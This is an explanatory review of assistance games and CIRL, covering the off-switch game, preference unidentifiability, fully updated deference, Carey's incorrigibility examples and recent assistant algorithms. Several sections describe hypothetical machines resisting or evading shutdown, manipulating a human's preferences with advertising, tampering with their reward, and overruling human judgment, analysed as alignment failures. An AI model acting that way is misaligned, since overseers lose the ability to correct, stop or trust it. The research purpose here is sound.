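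Garber and colleagues then show when the original result still holds. If the machine learns nothing from its observations that the human doesn't learn from hers, some optimal policy pair has the machine always defer. If the human learns nothing that the machine doesn't, some optimal pair has it never defer. This is close to a corollary of known theory, since a team loses nothing by leaving a decision to a member who knows everything relevant that the others know. The same is true of their theorem that better-informed players can always achieve at least as high a payoff. They call it the multi-agent counterpart of the value of information and derive it directly from a 2010 result by Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya about games with common interests.

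Their other results are about how often the machine defers, and the older theorems don't answer that question. In a variant of the file example, the human has version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the machine has code of type A or B:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | $+1$ | $-5$ |
| Version 1.1 | $-2$ | $+3$ |
| Version 2.0 | $+3$ | $+3$ |

In this example, giving the human more information makes the machine defer to her less. If she can see only the first digit of the version number, the machine should always wait for her approval. She approves on version 2.0 and refuses otherwise, for an expected payoff of 1. If she can see the whole number, the machine should run code A without asking and wait only with code B. She then knows that any code she has to judge is of type B, so she approves it on versions 1.1 and 2.0. The expected payoff rises to 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the machine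 always waited.

Letting the machine send her messages can have the same effect. If it can tell her everything it has observed, at least one optimal pair of policies has it always defer. But if the set of possible messages is limited, adding one message can turn a machine that always defers into one that almost never does, according to the full version, *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024).

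The critic can reproduce part of this with a human who follows a fixed rule. Garber and colleagues also study a human who ignores why the machine defers and approves whatever looks good given her own observations. Because her rule is known in advance, the machine faces a single-agent problem, and it still sometimes defers less when she knows more. But giving this human more information can also lower the pair's payoff. Good's theorem does not rule this out, because it applies to a single decision-maker who uses everything she learns, and this human ignores what she could infer from the machine's behaviour.

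Proving that a policy pair is optimal requires varying both players' rules, and the full version shows that finding such a pair is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known. Team theorists and Dec-POMDP researchers could have posed this problem and had the tools to work on it. The reason to ask who ends up making the decision came from the off-switch game. If the payoff function captured everything the human cared about, the answer would hardly matter, since no other pair could serve her better than an optimal one. Garber and colleagues reply that a payoff function may leave out some of what people want, and in that case she may have good reason to want the final say even when the optimal policy in the model is for the machine to act alone.

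## Whether uncertainty about values differs from uncertainty about facts

A machine may never detect that its payoff function leaves out something people care about. The same can happen with facts, as when a doctor never considers the disease her patient has. Defenders of assistance games still treat uncertainty about what people want as special. A critic sees the reward parameter $\theta$ as just another hidden variable that the machine learns about by Bayes' rule.

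The idea of learning values this way is also older than CIRL. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that has a probability distribution over values and updates it on new information. Armstrong traces the suggestion that machines could learn moral facts alongside ordinary ones to Dewey (2011).

### When the average is enough

In one respect, uncertainty about rewards is simpler than most uncertainty about facts. Suppose that the machine can learn nothing more about $\theta$, and that $\theta$ has no effect on how the world works. The machine's belief $b$ then stays the same, and the value of a policy $\pi$ is

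$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim b}\Big[\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t;\theta)\Big]\Big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \bar R(s_t,a_t)\Big], \quad \text{where} \quad \bar R(s,a) = \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, R(s,a;\theta).$$

The two averages can be taken in either order because the states the machine passes through don't depend on $\theta$. The machine can therefore ignore its uncertainty and plan for the single reward function $\bar R$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state this as Theorem 2 of the CIRL paper, for a robot that will see no more demonstrations.

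Their version uses the mean of $\theta$ itself. That is correct in the paperclip example, where the reward is linear in $\theta$, but not in general. If $\theta$ is the number of the locker that the human wants opened, and lockers 1 and 3 are equally likely, a machine that used the mean would open locker 2. The machine has to average the reward functions instead.

Uncertainty about how the world works is harder to average out. Suppose a bridge is equally likely to be sound or to collapse under the next load. Two crossings will both succeed with probability 1/2, but a planner who modeled the bridge as holding each load with an independent probability of 1/2 would calculate 1/4. Uncertainty about some facts does average out, however, so this does not separate values from facts. Whether a lottery ticket in a sealed envelope has won is a fact, but it affects only the payoff, so it averages out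 just as $\theta$ does if nobody can open the envelope.

The mean of $\theta$ is no longer enough to determine the best action once the machine can learn about the human's values. In the paperclip example, the machine can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. The mean of $\theta$ is 1/2 whether the machine is sure that the human values both items equally or thinks she is equally likely to want only paperclips or only staples. If it can't learn anything, it should make the mixed batch in both cases, for an expected value of 50. If it can ask her first, asking gains nothing when she values both equally, but it raises the expected value from 50 to 90 when she wants only one item.

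So a machine's uncertainty matters only while it expects to learn. The LessWrong forum post *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* argues that people who hope uncertainty will make machines cautious should think instead about expected information gain, which is how far, on average, the machine expects its later belief to diverge from its present one. A machine can be extremely uncertain about its utility function and still act as if it had a fixed one, if it expects no observation to change its belief. The post adds that the expected gain tends to fall to zero fairly quickly. Uncertainty about facts also stops mattering when there is nothing more to learn, since a doctor who can run no more tests simply picks the treatment with the best average result.

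### Preferences and mistakes

The defenders have a better argument about evidence. In most practical uses of a POMDP, the hidden state can eventually be observed. A forecaster who wrongly rules out a storm, for example, finds out when it arrives. A CIRL machine never observes its reward, so it can rely only on its model of the human to interpret the human's actions.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask how much a machine could learn if it already knew everything about her behaviour. They give it perfect knowledge of her environment and her policy $\pi$. It then has to split the policy into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. A pair fits her behaviour if

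$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove that, for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner produces $\pi$ from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward function meets the condition.

Suppose that a woman makes herself tea every morning and never coffee. At least three explanations fit:

| What she wants | How she chooses | What the machine should make |
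|---|---|---|
| Tea | She picks the best option | Tea |
| Coffee | She picks the worst option | Coffee |
| Neither more than the other | She makes tea whatever she wants | Either |

Each explanation predicts tea with certainty, so under Bayes' rule the machine's relative probabilities for them stay the same, even after a thousand mornings.

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning already knew that a person's behaviour can fit more than one reward function. Doubling every reward, for example, is harmless because it doesn't change which actions are optimal. Quite different reward functions can also make the same actions optimal, but the machine can tell them apart by watching an optimal person in enough different environments. If the machine doesn't know how rational the person is, watching her in more environments may not help. And if it assumes nothing about how she turns rewards into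 actions, then whatever it does, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes its regret at least half the largest possible.

Scientists usually deal with rival explanations of the same data by preferring the simpler one, which is why Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is about Occam's razor. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Take any pair $(p, R)$ that fits, and define a planner $-p$ that does with each reward function what $p$ would do with its negative. Then

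$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

The reversed pair fits equally well, and writing it down takes only two extra minus signs. We therefore can't use a preference for short programs to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

It also doesn't favour a sensible account of her over an absurd one. The explanations in the table are barely longer than a description of her behaviour alone. A sensible account has to specify how strong each of her biases is, including why thinking of an irrelevant number changes what she will pay for chocolate more than what she will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes the sensible account longer, but they offer this as a conjecture. Their proofs also assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the right answer is the shortest program.

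They conclude that a machine needs "normative assumptions", which no amount of observation can supply, and they compare this to David Hume's argument that what ought to be never follows from what is. They don't regard the problem as hopeless. People often agree when they judge one another's wishes and mistakes, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind.

A critic can answer that facts can be unidentifiable too. A scale that shows only the combined weight of two sealed boxes will never reveal the weight of each. Economists have also met this problem with values. The theory of revealed preference infers what people want from what they choose by assuming that they choose rationally, and behavioural economists have long attacked that assumption.

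But someone can open the boxes, and it is less clear what the equivalent would be for a person's values. If she says that she likes tea, that is more behaviour, and it also fits a person who dislikes tea and whose planner always says the opposite of what she wants. Measuring her brain doesn't obviously settle the matter either. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) remarks that a lot of heroin would probably do the most to increase the neural correlates of reward in its author's brain. Someone has to decide which measurement shows what a person wants, and further measurements can't settle that.

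### When the machine can change the answer

A geologist doesn't change what is underground by choosing where to drill. In a CIRL game, $\theta$ is also fixed, but real people's goals may not be. In *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, Armstrong argues that CIRL wrongly assumes that people know their own values and act on them rationally, or with a particular kind of noise. He imagines a machine that can start by manipulating the human, such as by tricking her, drugging her or showing her effective propaganda. The goal she pursues depends on whether it manipulates her.

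Suppose a woman wants handmade furniture, and the machine can make 10 units' worth of it. If the machine first shows her enough advertisements, she will ask for plastic furniture, of which it can make 90 units' worth. Two explanations fit everything she does. She may still want handmade furniture but be misled by the advertisements, or she may always have had a conditional preference, for plastic if she has seen the advertisements and for handmade if she hasn't.

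| | Advertisements mislead her | Her preference is conditional |
|---|---|---|
| No advertisements, handmade furniture | 10 | 10 |
| Advertisements, plastic furniture | 0 | 90 |

The machine should show her the advertisements if it gives the conditional preference a probability above 1/9. Formally, it is only learning about a $\theta$ that never changes, but Armstrong points out that in practice it is choosing which goal to serve. The example needs a reward that depends on past events, an extension of CIRL that he considers. The machine can't simply avoid manipulative actions, because to recognise them it would already have to know which of her goals is the real one. He suggests adjusting the prior so that neither goal is easier to satisfy, though he thinks it would be hard to say which preferences count as conditional.

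*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) generalises this danger. A learning process is "uninfluenceable" if background facts about the environment entirely determine what the machine learns. "Unriggability" is a weaker condition on how the process updates, and without it a machine may accept less reward under every reward function it considers possible, just to push its learning in a convenient direction. In the safest design, therefore, the machine treats what people want as an ordinary fact that it can discover but not alter. This favours the critic, since it makes the similarity between values and facts a design goal.

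This goal is hard to reach, however, because a learning process that people can modify while the machine is running will almost certainly be riggable. Designers therefore have to settle a great deal in advance. For example, if the process is "ask a parent", they have to define precisely what counts as asking and who counts as a parent.

### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has raised the best-known objection to relying on uncertainty about values, called the problem of fully updated deference. A machine in the off-switch game defers because the human knows something it doesn't. Once it has learned everything it expects to learn from her, it no longer has a reason to defer. It can foresee this, which may give it a reason to resist shutdown even before then.

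Suppose the machine thinks people want either red paperclips or yellow staples, with equal probability. Making the right item is worth 100 to them, and making the wrong one is worth 0. If the machine shuts down, people will get 60 by their own efforts, whichever item they want.

| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Guess, and make one item | 50 |
| Make half of each | 50 |
| Shut down | 60 |
| Resist shutdown, find out which item they want, and make it | 100 |

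The machine lets people switch it off if it lacks the last option, even though they are much worse at making office supplies, but resists being switched off if it has that option. This requires no new mathematics, because the machine's later observations of people serve the same function as the free and accurate gauge in the off-switch game.

If people do want one of the two items, they get 100 instead of 60 because the machine resists. But if they want forests, which the machine's prior leaves out, its plan is worth nothing to them, and the machine still resists being stopped. Its uncertainty protects people only against mistakes that its prior allows for.

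Learning also raises the standard that a human has to meet before the machine will listen to her. In the off-switch example, the action is worth 10 if it is good and $-20$ if it is bad. If the machine gives harm a probability $q$ of at most 1/3, and the human errs with probability $e$, deferring is better than acting only when

$$e < \frac{2q}{1+q}.$$

| Probability of harm, $q$ | Value of acting at once | Highest error rate at which deferring pays |
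|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 7 | 18% |
| 0.01 | 9.7 | 2% |
| 0.001 | 9.97 | 0.2% |

When the machine's estimate of the probability of harm falls from 0.2 to 0.01, deferring is worth $9.9 - 10.1e$, where $e$ is the human's error rate. Deferring is then better than acting only if she errs slightly less than one time in fifty. If the machine's estimate is correct, it is right to overrule anyone less reliable. If the true probability is still 0.2 and she errs 10% of the time, the machine will act and gain 4 on average, when deferring would have gained 6.8.

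Russell and Yudkowsky argued about the objection in comments that Astral Codex Ten published. Russell thought it misunderstood his proposal. He said a machine could be certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better goal a prior probability of zero, which should never happen. If they got the prior slightly wrong and the machine pursued a goal that gave people 99.9% of the possible benefit, people would probably still be far better off than without the machine. He also pointed out that "keep observing" is itself an action the machine can propose. Unless the machine is sure that observing is harmless, or already knows what people will answer, it has a reason to let them refuse.

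Yudkowsky replied that a machine stops exploring when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. It then maximises a weighted average of the values it still thinks people might have. He expects that, for any learning rule anyone can currently state, this average will be so far from what people value that maximising it would destroy everything they care about. According to the post, the two men disagree about whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. If so, the dispute is about the prior and the human model, and a failure to defer would only be the result of an error in them.

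### Carey's faulty machines

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, worked out what happens when the model contains a programming error. A human knows whether $\theta$ is 0 or 1, each with probability 0.5, and recommends an action, which the machine can follow or ignore. A cautious action is worth 1. A risky one is worth $2 - 52\theta$, so it brings 2 if $\theta = 0$ and $-50$ if $\theta = 1$. In 10% of cases, the machine's reward function has a plus sign where the minus should be. It then expects at least 2 from the risky action for either value of $\theta$ and takes it whatever the human recommends. Even if she always recommends the right action, the expected value is

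$$0.5(2) + 0.45(1) - 0.05(50) = -1.05.$$

Carey then looked for a shutdown button that would make the game worth playing:

| Design | What the faulty machine does | Best expected value |
|---|---|---|
| It can obey or ignore the button | Ignores it | Negative |
| Its code forces it to obey | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Forced to obey, but it can avoid the situation in which the button works | Avoids it | Negative |
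| The same, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a machine without the error | 0 |
| The same, with compensation for shutting down, when avoiding the button loses a little | Shuts down | Positive |
| The same, when avoiding the button gains a little | Avoids it | Negative |

The earlier theorems assume that the machine's belief about $\theta$ is correct, so they don't apply to these machines. With a wrong reward function or a wrong prior, the belief may not converge on the truth. Carey objects that people need a shutdown button precisely when their other precautions have failed, so the button shouldn't depend on those precautions having worked. He would prefer a small module that the machine has no incentive to remove and whose code is simple enough to verify. He also thinks it is quite feasible to describe such a system within CIRL.

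*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate over whether ignoring a shutdown command is a failure. Milli and colleagues argued in 2017 that it is a feature when machines overrule error-prone people, while Carey considered it a bug.

The sign error is an ordinary bug, and an engineer might catch it by comparing the machine's predictions with many people's recommendations. The faulty machine predicts that the human will recommend the cautious action less than 1% of the time, but she recommends it whenever $\theta$ is 1, so the mismatch would soon be clear. Milli and colleagues proposed an automatic check of this kind, in which the machine obeys for a while and then acts on its own only if its model has predicted the human's suggestions accurately.

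Carey describes a machine that passes this check and is still dangerous. The human always suggests a good action and never a bad one, but the machine's model represents both as the same action. The model predicts her suggestions perfectly, yet when the trial period ends, the machine performs the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the machine will ignore that instruction for as long as it runs.

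### Where the prior comes from

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, accepts that an assistant would eventually stop deferring, but doesn't consider this a flaw. If its designers specified the possible rewards and the human model correctly, it would by then be right about what people want. It would also have good reason not to stop learning too early. A machine with a billion years ahead of it would do better to spend a thousand of them learning one more bit about people's preferences if that had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of the result. Shah also sees nothing wrong with an assistant refusing some requests, since good parents would not kill themselves because an angry toddler wished them dead. A comment under *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* describes such a machine as "aligned but not corrigible".

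*Human Control* (2023) gives some formal support to the idea that a well-informed assistant would still stop when it should. It lists four conditions under which a CIRL machine is "shutdown aligned", which roughly means that it shuts down if it is sure an attentive human would ask it to. The machine must have learned the value of the model's hidden variable, be able to carry out its own shutdown, and know whatever the human has observed. The human must also never request an unnecessary shutdown. The conditions are demanding, and a machine with the wrong prior may believe it meets the first when it doesn't.

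Shah concedes that nobody knows how to specify the possible rewards or the human model correctly, so he doesn't regard assistance games as a solution to alignment. He also worries that a small error in the human model could cause a catastrophe, but he isn't sure, because there is plenty of evidence that people don't want to be murdered, and it is hard to misread.

The critic can call this model misspecification, a problem statisticians have always faced. Hidden state is certainly old mathematics, and a POMDP is enough to state the danger. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) does so in a proposition about machines that maximise expected reward in a POMDP. Shutting down gives a reward of 0 forever, while states that people consider catastrophic give a positive reward, because the reward function is a faulty proxy for what people want. The machine can also tamper with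 its reward and set it permanently to a high constant. From a catastrophic state, it can therefore always expect more reward by staying on. The proposition does not require the human to be a player.

Values differ from most facts in how an error can be found. The usual remedy for a misspecified model is to compare its predictions with what happens. This would reveal Carey's sign error, but not that a machine has mistaken someone's preferences for their opposite, because the reversed explanation also predicts everything she does. Collecting more data or preferring simpler models doesn't help. Someone has to assume what counts as a mistake, and if that assumption is wrong, checking the machine's predictions won't reveal it.

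This makes the source of the prior a harder problem for values than for most facts, but it doesn't make assistance games a new theory. Anyone who infers preferences from behaviour has the same problem, including economists who use revealed preference and engineers who use inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann proved their results with only one human, one policy and no second player. CIRL takes as inputs the two things in dispute, $P_0$ and the human's rule for acting.

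Russell replies that a good method for finding an answer is worth having even before it has produced one. Nobody can guess the square root of a trillion-digit number, he wrote to Astral Codex Ten, but someone who writes down an algorithm for square roots and proves it correct has made progress. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct rule for learning human preferences would almost certainly be much simpler than the preferences themselves. But the comparison is weaker on the most important point, checking the result. There is no agreed way to check what a machine has concluded about a person's values, whereas anyone can check a square root by multiplying it by itself.

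## What has been proved and built with assistance games

Russell's comparison with square roots is useful only if someone has an algorithm for solving assistance games, and in 2016 the joint reduction was practical only for tiny games. Researchers have since found faster ways to plan, built an assistant that helps people in Minecraft, and proved how quickly a human and a machine can learn to work together. A critic can accept all of these results and still doubt that anyone needed assistance games to get them.

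### Planning without listing the human's rules

In the joint reduction, the coordinator compares every rule that the human could follow. Malik and colleagues saw that this is unnecessary. Suppose the machine has a plan $\sigma$, which specifies its next action and how it will continue after each thing the human might do. Let $Q_H(\theta, a^H, \sigma)$ be the expected value of the human's taking action $a^H$ when her goal is $\theta$. A rule $\delta$ for the human is then worth the average of $Q_H$ over her possible goals. Each goal has its own term in this average, so the coordinator can choose her action for one goal without considering the others:

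$$\max_{\delta} \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, Q_H(\theta, \delta(\theta), \sigma) \;=\; \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, \max_{a^H} Q_H(\theta, a^H, \sigma).$$

With three human actions and ten goals, evaluating the left side means comparing 59,049 rules for each machine plan, while the right side needs only 30 values of $Q_H$. Malik and colleagues build the right-hand maximum into the Bellman update, in which a planner works backwards from the end of the game to calculate each plan's value. They prove that the modified update still finds an optimal policy and reduces the time and memory for each step by a factor of order $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$.

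They timed both versions on the cooking task with two ingredients:

| Possible recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | Out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
| 6 | Out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three recipes, the modified update was about 3,500 times faster than the standard one. With a third ingredient, the standard update failed to finish within two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. The paper also adapts two approximate planners and solves a game with about ten billion states.

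The new update can handle a human who makes mistakes, as long as the probability that she takes an action depends on how well it would turn out under the machine's plan. The joint reduction can't, because it relies on both players following the coordinator's instructions perfectly. Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot with real people, which they call very preliminary, and found some evidence that people teach a robot they are working with.

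Most of the techniques come from POMDP theory. Malik and colleagues show that the approximate planners converge by constructing a suitable POMDP and relying on existing proofs. But the shortcut comes from the structure of CIRL. The human sees everything, including $\theta$, so the planner can choose her best action separately for each situation. This isn't possible in a general Dec-POMDP, where a player has to take the same action in all the situations she can't tell apart.

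Malik and colleagues were the first to speed up POMDP planners for assistance games by using the fact that the best rule for any member of a team picks the best action for each thing that member might observe. A team theorist might find little new in the fact itself. Malik and colleagues also compare their update with earlier Dec-POMDP methods that discard bad strategies, and say that those methods don't guarantee an exponential saving without losing the optimal policy.

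### An assistant that builds houses

The cooking task has only a handful of recipes, and earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues designed a game with about $10^{400}$. A human and an assistant build a house in a Minecraft-like world, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells that can each hold one of ten block types, including air. Only the human can see the house plan. Both players gain 1 point for each block that either of them correctly places or removes, and lose 1 for each mistake. The game has more than 20,000 possible actions, though most are invalid at any given moment.

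They began with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method that adjusts a neural network according to the rewards it receives. PPO could build a house from a known plan but worked poorly as an assistant. An assistant that doesn't know the plan usually places blocks wrongly at first, so PPO learned to build almost nothing. The reward was also noisy because it depended on the human's actions as well as the assistant's.

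Scoring the assistant only on its own blocks helped slightly. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building so it could place the blocks itself.

Laidlaw and colleagues' own method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero can search because it is given the rules of the game. An assistant isn't given the human's next action or the plan of the house, so AssistanceZero's network has two extra outputs, which predict the block type at each location in the finished house and what the human will do next. The search uses both predictions to simulate the results of each action the assistant could take.

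They tested the assistants on 1,000 games with houses that the assistants had not seen in training, with a simulated human who imitated real players:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search during the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

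An assistant that works well with a simulated human may fail with a real one, so Laidlaw and colleagues put much of their work into the human model. They recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, and in half of the sessions an experienced player helped. They compared eight human models. Those that only maximised reward built much faster than people do and predicted their actions badly. The best imitation model predicted people's actions well but built too slowly, finishing 41% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for the real players. A hybrid called piKL, which searches for rewarding actions while staying close to what people usually do, finished 75% and predicted actions almost as well as the imitation model. They trained the final assistant with piKL.

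Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with assistants trained more like today's commercial ones. One learned to predict the builder's next action from 10,000 simulated games, much as a code-completion tool predicts the next line. They made another by fine-tuning this predictor on recordings of the expert helper, after trying 540 combinations of training settings. With the piKL model as the human, these assistants reduced the human's building actions from 245 to 240 and 241, while AssistanceZero reduced them to 179. The researchers did not test reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings, because they thought it would be hard to judge single actions in this game, many of which are just movements.

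In a study with real players, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in random order. On average, they rated the fine-tuned assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When a player removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

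A critic can point out that AssistanceZero solves a fixed-human POMDP and that its search is similar to an existing POMDP planner. A defender can reply that nobody had built an assistant for a problem of this size before. The human's role as a player appears mainly in the work around the POMDP. Half of the recorded sessions show how people behave when they have help, and Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each human model and tested it with all the others. All of this was possible under the older theories, so AssistanceZero is better evidence that assistance games can be useful than that they are a new theory.

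### Learning to cooperate

AssistanceZero learns from a simulated human whose behaviour is fixed. At ICML 2026, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues presented algorithms for a human and an assistant who both learn. In each of $T$ rounds, the human has a goal $\theta^{(t)}$, which may change between rounds. She acts, the assistant sees her action and replies, and both receive the same reward. The assistant, unlike the machine in CIRL, sees this reward, but it doesn't see what another reply would have earned.

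To measure how well they do, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues define assistance regret. For a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, it is

$$R_T^\alpha = \alpha \max_{\pi_H,\,\pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta^{(t)}\big) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(\pi_H^{(t)}, \pi_A^{(t)}; \theta^{(t)}\big).$$

The left-hand sum is the total reward of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight, and the right-hand sum is the reward the players actually received. Ordinary regret compares one learner with its own best fixed choice, which can hide a failure to cooperate. For example, if the human with two buttons wants coffee in half the rounds but always presses left, and the machine always makes tea, each has an ordinary regret of zero. But their assistance regret with $\alpha = 1$ is $T/2$, because the best pair of policies would have got every drink right.

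For $\alpha = 1-1/e$, or about 0.63, the main theorem gives the two players algorithms that run in time polynomial in the size of the game and have assistance regret that grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. Regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, so in the long run the pair earns at least about 63% of what the best pair would have earned.

The proof treats the assistant's policy as a menu $M$ that pairs each human action $x$ with one reply $y$. The human knows what she wants, so she picks the best item, and the menu is worth

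$$\max_{(x,\,y)\in M} r(x, y; \theta).$$

A new item adds at least as much to a short menu as to a longer menu that includes everything on the short one. This property is called submodularity, and mathematicians already had efficient methods for maximising submodular functions to within a factor of $1-1/e$.

No efficient learning algorithm can guarantee a better factor than $1-1/e$ unless P = NP, which most researchers think is false. To see why, suppose that the human has $k$ buttons that serve only as signals, and that each possible reply by the assistant satisfies some of her goals. Finding the $k$ replies that together satisfy the most goals is the maximum coverage problem, and Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that approximating it to within a better factor than $1-1/e$ is NP-hard. The same limit applies to a single planner who controls both players, so it doesn't come from their having to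 learn separately.

The human and the assistant find it harder to settle on a code when they learn separately. In the proposed method, the human works out good policy pairs from her past goals and follows her half of the current pair. For each of her actions, the assistant learns which reply has recently earned the most reward. The regret bound is lower if she changes her policy rarely and the assistant adapts quickly. In the two-button game, she should therefore choose a code and keep it long enough for the assistant to learn it from the rewards.

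If the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the human specify a new policy for the assistant through a series of actions, regret grows only as about $\sqrt{T}$. No algorithm can improve on this rate, apart from logarithmic factors. This lower bound comes from ordinary online learning, since the assistant faces a standard one-player problem when the human has only one action. Game theorists had also shown that finding the best equilibrium of a common-payoff game is intractable in general. Earlier work on how agents develop signals mostly did not analyse how fast they converge, and did not guarantee that they would reach the best code.

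These theorems make a stronger case for a new theory than AssistanceZero does. Their methods come from combinatorial optimisation and online learning rather than POMDP theory or the economics of agency. The menu works because the human knows her goal and can choose the best item, and Malik and colleagues' shortcut relies on the same fact. Team theorists could have stated the problem, but Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say they are the first to give provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games.

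However, the guarantee requires the human to run an algorithm too, and people don't choose between a left and a right button by solving an online optimisation problem. The goals also have to be fixed before play begins. If an opponent can choose them in response to what the players have done, there are games with two human actions and three goals in which any pair of learners has regret of at least $T/6$. Each round is a single exchange, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave longer interactions with a fixed goal for future work.

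### Doubts from two researchers in the field

In *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Lawrence Chan reviews his own paper on the assistive bandit. He thinks only two of its contributions mattered much. One is the proof that a robot can do lasting harm by ignoring that a human is still learning what she likes, and the other, arguably, is the use of deep reinforcement learning to solve the resulting POMDP. The paper called it surprising that an informative human can be a better partner than one who would do best alone, but he now finds this "pretty obvious". He suspects the setting was too simple to be interesting, and says the paper avoided the question of how to build its main idea into a practical algorithm.

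Chan remembers the main idea as new to the researchers he was writing for, though not very useful. He also says CIRL clearly inspired the paper, which doesn't mention CIRL. He thinks the omission was an overreaction to reviewers of an earlier version. Someone who judged the influence of assistance games by citations would therefore miss this paper.

Chan's broader complaint is that assistance games proved too hard to apply to large models. He writes that by 2022 engineers usually trained a reward model on human preferences and then trained a neural network to score well on it. In that method, no human acts alongside the machine, and nothing explicitly represents the human's uncertainty about what she wants. AssistanceZero has since shown that an assistance game can have an enormous number of goals, but Chan is right that the usual way of training chatbots was developed without assistance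 games.

Rohin Shah thinks well of assistance games but doubts that they suit the way engineers build AI systems. He would be keen to work on them if he expected advanced AI to come from explicit planning or search, where designers could write the uncertainty about human goals directly into the program. But deep learning searches for a program that does well in training, and the intelligence is in the program it finds. To be safe in the way assistance games suggest, this program would have to be unsure what people want and learn it from their behaviour. Training only constrains what the program does on the training examples, and many programs that don't reason in this way could do equally well on them.

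AssistanceZero illustrates the difficulty. Its designers explicitly trained it to predict goals and used those predictions in a search, but the finished assistant did just as well without the search. Its choices then came straight from a trained network, so its good scores don't show whether it would still try to find out what someone wanted in situations unlike its training games. Shah's argument means that training a system in an assistance game is not enough to show that it has the properties of the game's optimal player, but it doesn't make the theorems wrong or unoriginal.

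### Assistants that use language models

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a way to train a language model in an assistance game. The human's and the assistant's messages would be their actions, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another, which could read the task, would judge the finished conversation. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions and less to gain by fooling the user, because the judge would still give it a low score. This is only a proposal, and Shah's objection would apply to it directly.

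Other researchers have kept the reasoning about goals outside the trained network. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025), by Ma, Qu, Bobu and Hadfield-Menell, observes that nobody had yet applied assistance games to modern language-model agents. Users of these agents state their goals in ordinary language and may change them, so the designer can't list all the goals in advance. The paper therefore extends assistance games using open-universe POMDPs, in which the set of objects can be unknown or change. Its method uses a language model to track possible goals during a conversation. In three kinds of task, the method helped the assistant act on the user's preferences and kept a readable record of the goals it inferred.

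*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) studies when an assistant should ask a question before acting. It defines a conversational assistance game and applies the fixed-human reduction to it. Exact planning in ordinary language is intractable, so the paper's method, REVOIR, looks only one exchange ahead. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much better the assistant would act after hearing them. It asks only if the expected improvement is worth the user's time.

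This differs from asking whatever would reduce uncertainty most. Suppose an assistant making breakfast doesn't know whether the user drinks dairy milk or which of two plates she prefers, and both options are equally likely in each case. The wrong milk would lower her utility by 0.6 and the wrong plate by 0.02. Either answer would remove the same amount of uncertainty, but asking about the milk gains 0.3 on average and asking about the plate gains 0.01. If each question takes time worth 0.05 to her, the assistant should ask only about the milk.

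Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on household cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. Given examples of users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of the preferences of users in the examples and 56.0% of those of new users. A model that earlier researchers had fine-tuned for these tasks satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. Without examples, REVOIR satisfied about half the preferences, roughly matching the assistant that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many questions.

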